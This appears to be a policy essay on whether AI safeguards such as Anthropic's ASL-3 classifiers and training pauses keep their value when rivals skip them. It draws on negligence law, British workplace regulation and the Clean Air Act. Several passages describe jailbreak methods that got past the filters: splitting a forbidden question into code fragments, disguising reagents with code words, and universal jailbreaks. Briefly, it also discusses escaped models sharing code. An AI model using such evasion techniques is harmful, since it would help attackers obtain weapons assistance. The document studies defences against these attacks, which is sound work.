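# The value of AI safeguards that rivals do not adopt

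## Direct and indirect benefits of a safeguard that rivals skip

An AI safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, or a halt in training until security has improved. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and they mostly choose their own safeguards. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management in the field is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

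Many developers set out their choices in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops.

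AI companies differ a good deal in their safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade, while xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the European developer Mistral failed. Those grades rest on reviewers' judgement, but tests of the companies' models show a similar spread. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried a common set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) on four flagship models in July 2026. They found no jailbreak that worked reliably across a whole field of dangerous requests against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many that did against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold.

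A company considering a new safeguard can nearly always name a rival that does without it. A unilateral safeguard is one that a developer adopts whether or not its rivals do. Its direct risk reduction is the harm it prevents through the developer's own models, minus the harm that still occurs because people switch to a rival's model. Its indirect value is the harm it prevents by changing what rivals, regulators or defenders do.

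### Filters and pauses

The arguments about unilateral safeguards apply very differently to a filter and to a pause.

A classifier safeguard is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Access checks limit risky functions to customers who have verified their identity. Both are added to a finished product. They use some computing power and engineering time and wrongly refuse some customers, but they don't slow the training of the developer's next model. Rivals that lack these safeguards would not have to invent anything to adopt them. Timm and colleagues note that developers have publicly described the necessary defences and already run them in production.

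A pause is a halt or delay in training or releasing a model until safeguards are ready. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its newest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between the model's behaviour and human intentions). Six weeks matters because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A pause shortens a developer's lead, the time by which its best model is ahead of its rivals'. Anthropic has also begun a milder restriction. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable (InfoQ, *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*, 2026).

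When rivals don't adopt the same safeguard, a filter loses value because the people it blocks can go elsewhere, and a pause loses value because a rival releases the dangerous capability anyway, on a date the pausing company does not control. Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a race began regardless.

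Gan's model quantifies the case of the pause. Three companies race through a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that this takes 18 months when the companies race. It would take 69 months under a rule binding all three to the research effort that is best for them jointly. If one company adopts that slower effort alone, the other two slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of actual risk. The model also doesn't include a filter, so it doesn't show whether screening requests is worthwhile when others do not.

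### The switching share

When only one developer uses a filter, the amount of misuse it prevents depends on the switching share, which is the fraction of blocked misuse that succeeds anyway through another developer's model.

Suppose 100 people try to use a developer's model for something harmful, and all of them would succeed without a filter. The filter stops 90, but 63 of those (70%) go on to succeed with a rival's model, so the filter prevents 27 harms. If 50% of those 90 succeeded with a rival's model, it would prevent 45, and if 90% did, it would prevent 9. If no rival offered an unfiltered model of similar ability, it would prevent close to 90.

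The 70% is an illustrative figure. Williams and colleagues offer no estimate, and a company cannot measure the share from its own logs because they don't show where blocked users go next. Preventing 27 of 90 attempts also may not prevent 30% of the harm. The people who give up after one refusal are probably less determined, while a well-funded group will keep looking, so the true benefit is probably smaller. However, some of the gravest worries concern people with little skill, who are also the least able to find and run a substitute. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

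Some companies' policies recognize that a safeguard may reduce risk less when rivals skip it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework said that a rival's unprotected model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk"; OpenAI published a new framework in November 2026, according to InfoQ. This reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Williams and colleagues list several baselines that companies use, including human performance without AI, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and the models rivals already offer. They find the last of these odd by the standards of other industries, since an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Yet at least six of the thirteen frameworks they examined had an explicit or implied competitor clause,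 which lets a developer change its safeguards because of what rivals do.

### When would a lone filter prevent nothing?

Williams and colleagues consider a company that wants to drop a safeguard after a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker protection. They argue that the company can lower its protection to match without adding to total misuse only if three conditions hold. Under those same conditions, keeping the safeguard would be useless.

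A weaker rival model undermines a safeguard only if attackers know about that model. The GovAI team question whether they do, since a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public knowledge and a would-be attacker may open the best-known product. If that product has a filter and the obscure one does not, the filter still prevents some misuse. But this protection probably weakens over time. Public rankings of weak safeguards help press companies to improve, but attackers can also use them to find weaker models, and Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another.

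Attackers must also be able to switch easily to a rival's product. Williams and colleagues think switching costs are usually low, but not always. Moving from a closed model, which the developer runs on its own servers, to an open one, which the user has to download and run, can require hardware and technical skill. Some attackers will also already be working with the protected product. This condition is also rated "questionable".

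Attackers must also gain nothing from using both models together, a condition the team considers unlikely to hold. Two models with different strengths can do more harm in combination than either can alone, so an attacker who already has the rival's unprotected model would still benefit from a second one, which the filter withholds. A simple switching share does not capture this effect, because it counts every attacker who moves to the rival as a complete failure of the filter, even when his attack ends up less effective.

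The conditions also assume that the unprotected rival is equally capable, which is often untrue. If the rival is a generation behind, some people who switch to it will fail, which lowers the switching share because it counts only successes. The share reaches 100% only if the rival is equally capable, widely known to be unprotected, and easy to move to, and if combining it with the protected model offers no advantage.

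A company would have trouble establishing that its filter is pointless, because it would have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside. Developers struggle to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for them. Competitive pressure also favours the conclusion that protection can be relaxed, so errors are likely to lean that way.

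### Accidents and loss of control

The switching argument is about people who want to do harm, so it is much weaker when the harm comes to someone who was not looking for it.

People who receive dangerous health advice from a chatbot, or whose delusions it feeds, did not go looking for an unsafe product, so a company that makes its chatbot safer protects its own users whatever other companies do. Williams and colleagues argue that accident risk probably grows with the number of people exposed, so a company that lowers its protection because a rival has none adds its own users to those already at risk. The exception is a safeguard so irritating that customers switch to a less careful product, where they are still at risk.

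Loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can stop it, differs again because each unprotected model adds a separate chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of such an event and say a second one like it "could double that probability". If the two chances are independent, the exact total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. A developer that removed its own 1% entirely would roughly halve the total, to 1%, even if its rival did nothing. With three such models the total is 2.97%, and one developer doing the same would cut it by about a third.

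In general, making one developer's model safe reduces the total risk by that model's own risk multiplied by the chance that no other model causes the disaster. When the risks are low, that chance is close to one, so a lone safeguard keeps nearly all its value. It loses more of its value when the risks are high. For example, if each of two models had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 75%, and making one of them perfectly safe would only reduce it to 50%.

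It is also doubtful that different companies' models would fail independently. Developers train their models in similar ways, and a flaw in the shared method could make them all fail together. One company's extra care would then matter less unless it corrected that flaw. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models might exchange code or reinforce one another's behaviour. Each additional unsafe model would then add more than its own share of the risk, and one company's care would matter more.

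### Counting the indirect value

Whatever direct reduction survives is only part of the account. A safeguard that one company adopts alone can have four further effects:

- It can show that the measure is workable and so help make it good practice, meaning the precautions a regulator or court expects of any competent operator in the field.
- It can supply evidence from real use to people who are drafting regulation.
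- It can lead rivals to copy it without any legal duty, because employees, customers or journalists ask for it or because the developer has published the method.
- It can buy time in which defenders, researchers or governments prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes common.

Anthropic has based much of its public case on this kind of influence over rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" and says that when job candidates tell other companies which practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies soon take an interest in it. He is describing his own firm's influence, though, and a rival may take an interest in a safeguard without adopting it. A more concrete example is OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that it would match Anthropic's commitment to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, according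 to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But when Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, it recalled its hope that other companies would introduce similar policies, and Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, read the announcement as an admission that the hope had not come true.

The direct and indirect parts fit into one sum:

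benefit = harm blocked on the developer's own model × (1 − switching share)
+ chance that others adopt the measure because of it × harm prevented if they do
+ value of time gained
− added risk from a lost lead

The developer then weighs the result against the money and computing power the safeguard uses, the customers it turns away, and the good that a delayed model would have done in the meantime. Every quantity here is an expected value, and most are guesses.

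The direct benefit is the risk reduction from the safeguard itself, which is 27 harms prevented in the filter example. The indirect benefit comes from other developers adopting the measure, whether through good practice, regulation or copying. Suppose a rival installs a comparable filter and the share of blocked users who switch to another model falls from 70% to 20%. The first company's filter now prevents 72 harms out of its 90 blocked attempts, a gain of 45. If there was a 20% chance that the rival would do this because of the first company's example, the expected gain is 9, and the total rises from 27 to 36. This understates the effect, since the rival's filter also stops people who would have started with the rival's model.

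The second line counts only adoption that the safeguard brings about. A rival that would have installed a filter anyway, because a law required it or an incident had frightened its board, adds nothing. The harm prevented also depends on which models remain unprotected. If two capable models are unprotected and one of them acquires a filter, most attackers can use the other, so the switching share hardly changes. The large gain comes when attackers lose the last easy alternative. Persuading one rival may therefore prevent little harm and persuading all of them a great deal, which gives a binding rule an advantage over imitation.

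A company that drops a safeguard may give others a reason to drop theirs, particularly if their frameworks contain competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off a rapid decline in standards. The indirect value of keeping an existing safeguard therefore includes any decline in other companies' standards that it prevents.

For a simple filter, the last two lines are usually close to zero, and the decision depends on whether preventing 27 or 36 harms justifies a modest cost. For a pause, they can outweigh everything else. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that if responsible developers paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. But Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing to set an example induces others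 to race as well. If that is right, the formula overstates the harm of a pause, because part of the danger it attributes to losing a lead comes from the race to keep it.

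## How one company's safeguard becomes expected practice

One company's safeguard can spread to other developers by becoming good practice, so that a company without it has to justify its absence to judges, inspectors and auditors.

A company that uses a safeguard in a real product shows whether it works, what it costs and what it breaks. Rivals can then no longer defend themselves by claiming that it can't be done, and courts, regulators and auditors may begin to expect it of everyone. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Wildeford calls this a common path for safety standards. He notes that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through industry associations, and US regulators later built on them. He thinks lawmakers need such a trial period to tell whether a rule is workable or will backfire.

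Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, in use since May 2025, are a good test of the argument because the company has published how they work, some of what they cost, and several of the ways people have broken them.

### What the ASL-3 protections do

As a precaution, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's safety framework required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides them into deployment measures, which make the model hard to misuse, and security measures, which make its weights hard to steal. The weights are the model's trained numbers, and anyone with a copy could run the model without any filter.

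The main deployment measure is a pair of classifier safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. Researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then produces thousands of sample questions and answers for each category, which the researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise with known jailbreaks. They train two smaller language models on the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

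Experts told Anthropic that novices would need sustained help with a weapon, which the company took to mean dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore designed its filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The filters are not meant to withhold single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, and at first they covered only biological weapons.

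Several slower measures support the filters. More powerful classifiers search past conversations for signs of a jailbreak, contractors watch public forums and black markets, and outsiders can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Organisations with a legitimate need can get an exemption after vetting. When a new jailbreak turns up, Anthropic generates many variations of it and retrains the filter on them. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), retraining takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation takes one to two hours, though installing the new filter can take days. On this basis, the company expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

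The security measures consist of more than 100 controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Company laptops block software that isn't on an approved list. The most unusual control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up so much space that a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or in related roles. The company didn't try to defend against governments that target it specifically, or against insiders with privileged access.

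### What production showed

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to 405 people invited to attack a prototype of their classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused too many legitimate requests. A lighter version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real user traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

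A company that pays almost a quarter more to answer each question is at a real disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, and on this evidence the rival could reasonably have called the filter impractical. That claim would have been harder to defend a year later. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper successor that they developed after further attacks had exposed weaknesses in the original.

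Some attackers had split a forbidden question into fragments, such as separate functions in a long piece of code, and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had told the model to answer in code words, calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the filters it replaced. They reduced the compute by screening everything with a lighter classifier and passing only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the protected model already produces internally. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

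| System | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100%) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

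The 3.5% compares the new system with the old filters, not with the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% fall in refusals, measured from the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. Measured from the 0.073% rate of the earlier filters in the table, the fall is about 32%, so most of the improvement had already happened. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two intermediate designs, but still only five in every 10,000, and that figure includes queries it was right to refuse.

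An average over all traffic doesn't show which users a classifier wrongly blocks most often. In one test, after Anthropic retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks, the share of biology questions from a graduate-level science exam that it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Few users ask such questions, so the overall rate stays low, but a biologist may be blocked often. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology in the training data would help.

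There is good evidence that the filters stop attackers, but the figures in the table are less precise than they look. In 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew harmfully detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. With only one such event, the true rate could be several times higher, so the ranking of the four systems is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme broke the third system with a universal jailbreak, using automated tools and substantial effort. However, successful attacks often make the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. All of these measurements come from Anthropic, but outside tests by Timm and colleagues support the same conclusion for one of its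 later models.

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it concluded that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that it had put the measures in place on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The published figures support this for the filters. There is much less evidence for the security controls, for which Anthropic has given the share of staff involved but no total cost and no measure of how much harder theft has become. Anthropic also warned that the same might not hold at higher levels, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

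### A tug without a working radio

Negligence law is the most direct way to turn a proven safeguard into a duty for everyone, because courts can apply it without a new statute. Its classic case on new technology involved two tugs.

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges up the US east coast. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge before New York. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and one barge from each tow later sank. Neither tug had heard the government radio forecasts of increasing winds. Both captains had brought their own radio sets, but neither set worked properly. Four other tugs on the same route had gone into the breakwater, and three of their captains testified that they had received the forecasts.

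The trial judge, Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tug owner at fault because he found that radio was close to universal on coastal tugs. One captain had put the share at 90%. The tug owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, counted only sets supplied by owners and found that just one company supplied them. That did not establish a general custom among owners, but he held that none was needed, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and courts must decide what prudence requires. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave warnings that a tug could not get any other way.

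Many tugs carried radios at the time of the T.J. Hooper case, though few owners supplied them, and sailors knew from experience how useful they were. People often retell the case as if hardly any tug had one. Judge Learned Hand observed that some tugs had sets and some did not, and said that this was enough to decide the case. His broader statement, that some precautions are so essential that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone omits them, went further than the facts required. The case is therefore weaker support for a duty based on one company's example than it first appears.

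In principle, then, negligence law requires no adopters at all. An adopter matters because it provides evidence, and Anthropic's papers supply the kind of facts that Hand relied on, such as a low running cost and a measured failure rate. In a 1947 decision Hand turned his reasoning into a formula, under which a precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a safeguard that only lowers the probability, P is the amount by which it does so. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. At 23.7% extra computing, the filter costs $237 million a year, so it is due only if it cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points. At 1% it costs $10 million, and a cut of 0.1 points is enough. The dollar figures are invented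 and leave out the cost of wrongful refusals, but they show what a year of engineering did to the legal argument. The amount of risk a claimant must prove fell by a factor of more than 20.

A claimant must also show that the precaution would have made a difference. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, and the captain of the *Hooper* said at first that he quite likely would have. A developer sued after an attack could reply that the attacker would have used another company's model, a defence based on the switching share. This defence weakens as more companies install filters, so wider adoption helps a claimant even under Hand's rule, where custom isn't decisive.

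The duty was to have a working radio, and both tugs failed that test even though they had radios on board (the one on the *Montrose* was home-made). By the same reasoning, an AI developer wouldn't meet its duty just by having a filter that anyone could get past in an afternoon. Hand also used the price of a radio in 1932, four years after the storm. A more careful court would ask what was available when the harm happened, so the date on which a company publishes a workable method could matter a good deal to its rivals.

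Wildeford requires more than Hand did. He argues that a measure can support a negligence claim once experts generally approve of it and it is common, though not necessarily universal, in the industry. He draws on a paper by the legal and policy researchers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who list a failure to install reasonable safeguards against malicious use among the situations in which AI companies might be liable. Wildeford's version is a better guide to what a cautious lawyer would advise. A judge may find a whole industry negligent, but a finding of negligence is easier to justify when several competitors already take the precaution.

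### Relevant good practice

In Britain, workplace regulators rather than judges do much of the work of turning one company's safeguard into expected practice. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect their workers, and other people affected by their activities, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, English courts have read that phrase to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

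Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, usually begin by asking whether the employer follows relevant good practice, rather than making that comparison from scratch. By "relevant good practice", HSE means risk-control standards that it has judged to satisfy the law. These can come from HSE's approved codes and guidance, from standards bodies or trade associations, or from unwritten practice established in a sector. An employer that doesn't follow them has to show that its own method is at least as good.

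Some organisations go beyond good practice, for instance because they want to be the best in their field. According to HSE's guidance, this doesn't mean that their stricter controls are reasonably practicable for everyone, and inspectors don't enforce such controls until HSE has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. HSE also cautions that a practice isn't necessarily good enough just because every firm follows it.

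Of the three legal routes, this one depends most on many companies adopting a measure. A regulator can shorten the process by endorsing the measure early, but one company's example doesn't create an obligation for others. In May 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that filters of this kind weren't the standard approach for language models. An AI regulator working on HSE's principles would have had to wait or make its own assessment. By February 2026, when some other companies had installed comparable filters, it could have begun to call them a practice. No such regulator oversees frontier models in Britain, so this route doesn't bind developers now, though a duty could develop this way.

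Auditors normally check a company against written criteria. Such criteria already exist for most of Anthropic's ASL-3 security controls. Anthropic took many of the controls from established guidance, including the catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST, and considered only the limit on outgoing data to be fairly novel. Measures such as two-person approval are already good practice outside the AI industry, so a developer whose weights were stolen could hardly claim that it was waiting for an AI company to adopt them first. But the filters had no counterpart in ordinary computer security, so an auditor can't hold a company to them until someone has turned the published results into a standard with a pass mark.

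### The best controlled similar source

American air pollution law gives a single adopter far more influence. Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on toxic pollutants, such as mercury and benzene, for each category of industrial plant. For a new plant, the limit can't be weaker than the control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source". If one plant in the category has reached a level of control, every new one must at least match it. The EPA can't weaken this minimum to reduce costs, but it does consider cost when deciding whether to set a stricter limit.

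The statute sets an easier standard for existing plants than for new ones. A single leading plant can set the standard for new plants, but the minimum for existing plants is the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants.

Applied to AI, such a rule would require each new model to be at least as well protected as the best protected similar model already in use. Anthropic's filters could have set the minimum for comparable new models as soon as the filters were running, long before they became customary. For older models still on sale, a regulator would have averaged the safeguards of the five best protected developers, since well under 30 companies develop frontier models.

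In 1990, Congress told the EPA to base its limits on toxic air pollutants on what the best-controlled sources already achieved. For the previous two decades, the agency had to justify each limit by the risk to health, and it issued only a handful. The new rule let it act without first proving how dangerous every pollutant was. A similar rule is attractive for AI, where the risks are hard to quantify, but the EPA's rule works because inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney. Nobody can measure prevented misuse in the same way. The nearest substitute is the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts, which depends on who is attacking and what they are paid, so a company could make its filter look better by inviting weaker attackers.

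If cost doesn't count, the rule would also let a rich company burden its competitors by adopting an expensive measure of modest value that every newcomer would then have to buy. That danger is small for a filter that adds 1% to computing costs. It would have been more serious at 23.7%, and it would be severe for a security programme that only the largest companies could staff.

### What one company's example leaves open

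Anthropic has shown that a filter is feasible, but not that it is needed. In *The T. J. Hooper*, two barges had sunk, and the decisions of the other captains showed how useful a forecast was. There is no comparable event for AI and biological weapons. Anthropic's deployment report describes the possibility that AI helps people obtain such weapons as "not yet empirically established". In February 2026 the company wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It added that further research, including a long laboratory trial, hadn't shown that the risk was high, and admitted that this uncertainty weakened its case for action by the rest of the industry.

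Two of the legal routes, Hand's formula and the British test, weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk, but a demonstration provides good numbers only for the burden. The missing evidence about risk matters less as the burden falls, because even a small risk justifies a precaution with little burden. When the burden is high, the missing evidence could defeat the argument for requiring the precaution.

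#### Can a smaller company do it?

A small developer pays less in total to run the filters because the cost depends on traffic, but the fixed costs don't shrink in the same way. Anthropic tuned its final classifier from one of its own smaller models, drew on thousands of hours of paid attacks, and dedicated a team of engineers to the system. Its security controls covered everything from office visitors to code review. Anthropic's experience doesn't show that a company with 50 employees could do the same.

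The component that needs the least computation looks easy to transfer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter based on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. In their tests, a probe alone stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. A poorer developer that runs its own model could therefore afford a rougher version of the safeguard. A firm that resells access to someone else's model can't see the internal signals that a probe reads, so it would have to rely on its supplier or on an external filter.

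#### Models that anyone can download

Almost every ASL-3 deployment measure depends on the developer running the model on servers it controls. The filter sits between the user and the model, monitoring requires records of conversations, and fixes work because every user gets the new version. Someone who downloads a model can delete the filter, and the developer cannot see the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its standard that its tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a developer that releases its weights.

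For developers who publish their weights, Anthropic's example shows only what they could do if they stopped publishing. An AI regulator would have to decide whether open and closed models are similar. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA distinguish between classes, types and sizes of plant within a category, and an AI regulator would probably face strong pressure to do the same. If it put open models in a separate class, the filters would set no standard for them, and attackers could use those models instead. If it put all models in one class, the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable ones. Whether to impose such a ban is a much larger question than whether a filter is affordable, and Anthropic's experience can't settle it.

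#### Safeguards that outsiders can't inspect

A safeguard can influence others only to the extent that they can see it. Anthropic has published the general method, its costs and the test results, and said it hoped the details would help other companies build similar protections. But Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system, and the public deployment report is redacted. Anthropic also does not disclose the specific threats it considers or its arrangements for models that run on partners' systems. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a list of the most promising routes to a biological weapon would itself be dangerous.

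The gaps affect rivals and judges differently. An engineer at another company knows enough to build a comparable filter, but an outsider who wants to know whether the filter covers the right threats has to take Anthropic's word for it. A court can partly overcome this by ordering disclosure and calling witnesses. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the most useful testimony came from other captains, one of whom testified that he regarded radio as necessary equipment. A regulator drafting a general rule may lack those powers, and would learn little from a safeguard that a company only claimed to have.

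#### Precedents that don't last

Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments whenever they like, as Wildeford points out, citing Google's removal of its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to switch off the ASL-3 protections if it found that a model didn't need them. Doing so would have given every rival an argument that the measure wasn't worth keeping. The company has since narrowed that option. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) includes a plan to maintain or improve the protections, with filters at least as robust as the first version, and lists "example-setting" as one way the company hopes to move the industry.

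The slowness of the law is harder to fix. Wildeford notes that aviation had decades to turn voluntary habits into regulation, and he doubts that AI will allow as much time. Hand's ruling came four years after the storm. Anthropic redesigned its filters within a year of the first paper, so a court or agency that had required the 2025 design would have imposed filters far more expensive and easier to break than the ones that replaced them. A duty to keep an effective filter, like the tug owner's duty to keep an effective radio, would still have applied after the redesign.

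## How one company's safeguard supplies evidence for regulation

A legislature writing a new legal requirement for AI developers usually lacks tested wording, figures for the cost of compliance, a record of how the measure fails in practice, and a company in the industry that won't fight the bill. A developer that has already adopted the safeguard can supply all four.

California's first attempt to regulate advanced AI ran into this lack of evidence. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, install shutdown mechanisms and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' bill summary, *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted any rules to be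 based on empirical evidence and able to change with the technology. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53, which he signed that September.

### What a company can offer a legislator

A September 2024 essay published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, describes a plan for company policies to become drafts of law. Its author had worked with METR to develop the idea of safety frameworks. The plan relies on "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must delay release or training until certain safeguards are in place. Companies would try out such commitments for a year or two. Standards bodies and auditors would then take them up, and policymakers could turn the ones that had proved practical into regulation, perhaps about two years after the essay.

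The laws came sooner, so the people writing them had only early versions of the practice to learn from. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI within ten months of the essay, and California enacted SB 53 within about a year.

A company can publish measurements of what its safeguards cost, as Anthropic did for its filters. Its failures are also useful. Anthropic used its capability thresholds for two and a half years before concluding that they were much more ambiguous than it had expected. If a legislature had copied those thresholds into law in 2023, it would have needed to pass another law to correct them, whereas Anthropic only had to revise a policy.

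Political support is harder to trace. The registered opponents of SB 53 included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. No frontier developer is named on either side, although Anthropic has written that it championed transparency legislation of this kind. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, argued that the bill required an impractical amount of planning for speculative harms. Because some companies had adopted safeguards first, the bill's sponsors could reply that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily.

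### Exceeding the rules as a signal

In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) offers a theory of why a company would do more than the law requires and then welcome a stricter law. In the model, a government would like to require a cleaner technology but doesn't know how much it costs. Two firms do know, and one can use the technology more cheaply than its rival, perhaps because it owns the know-how. That firm can't persuade the government just by saying that compliance is cheap, because it benefits from the rule whether or not the claim is true. Adopting the technology early is more convincing because it costs the firm money, and costs more if the technology is expensive.

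In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the clean technology costs the leading firm either nothing or 12.5% of the highest price any customer would pay. It costs the rival 25 percentage points more in either case. If the government requires the technology, the rival's higher costs drive customers to the leader. With each firm's profit before regulation set at 100, the leader's profit rises to 156 when its own cost is zero and to 127 when it is 12.5%. The rival's profit falls to 25 and 14, respectively.

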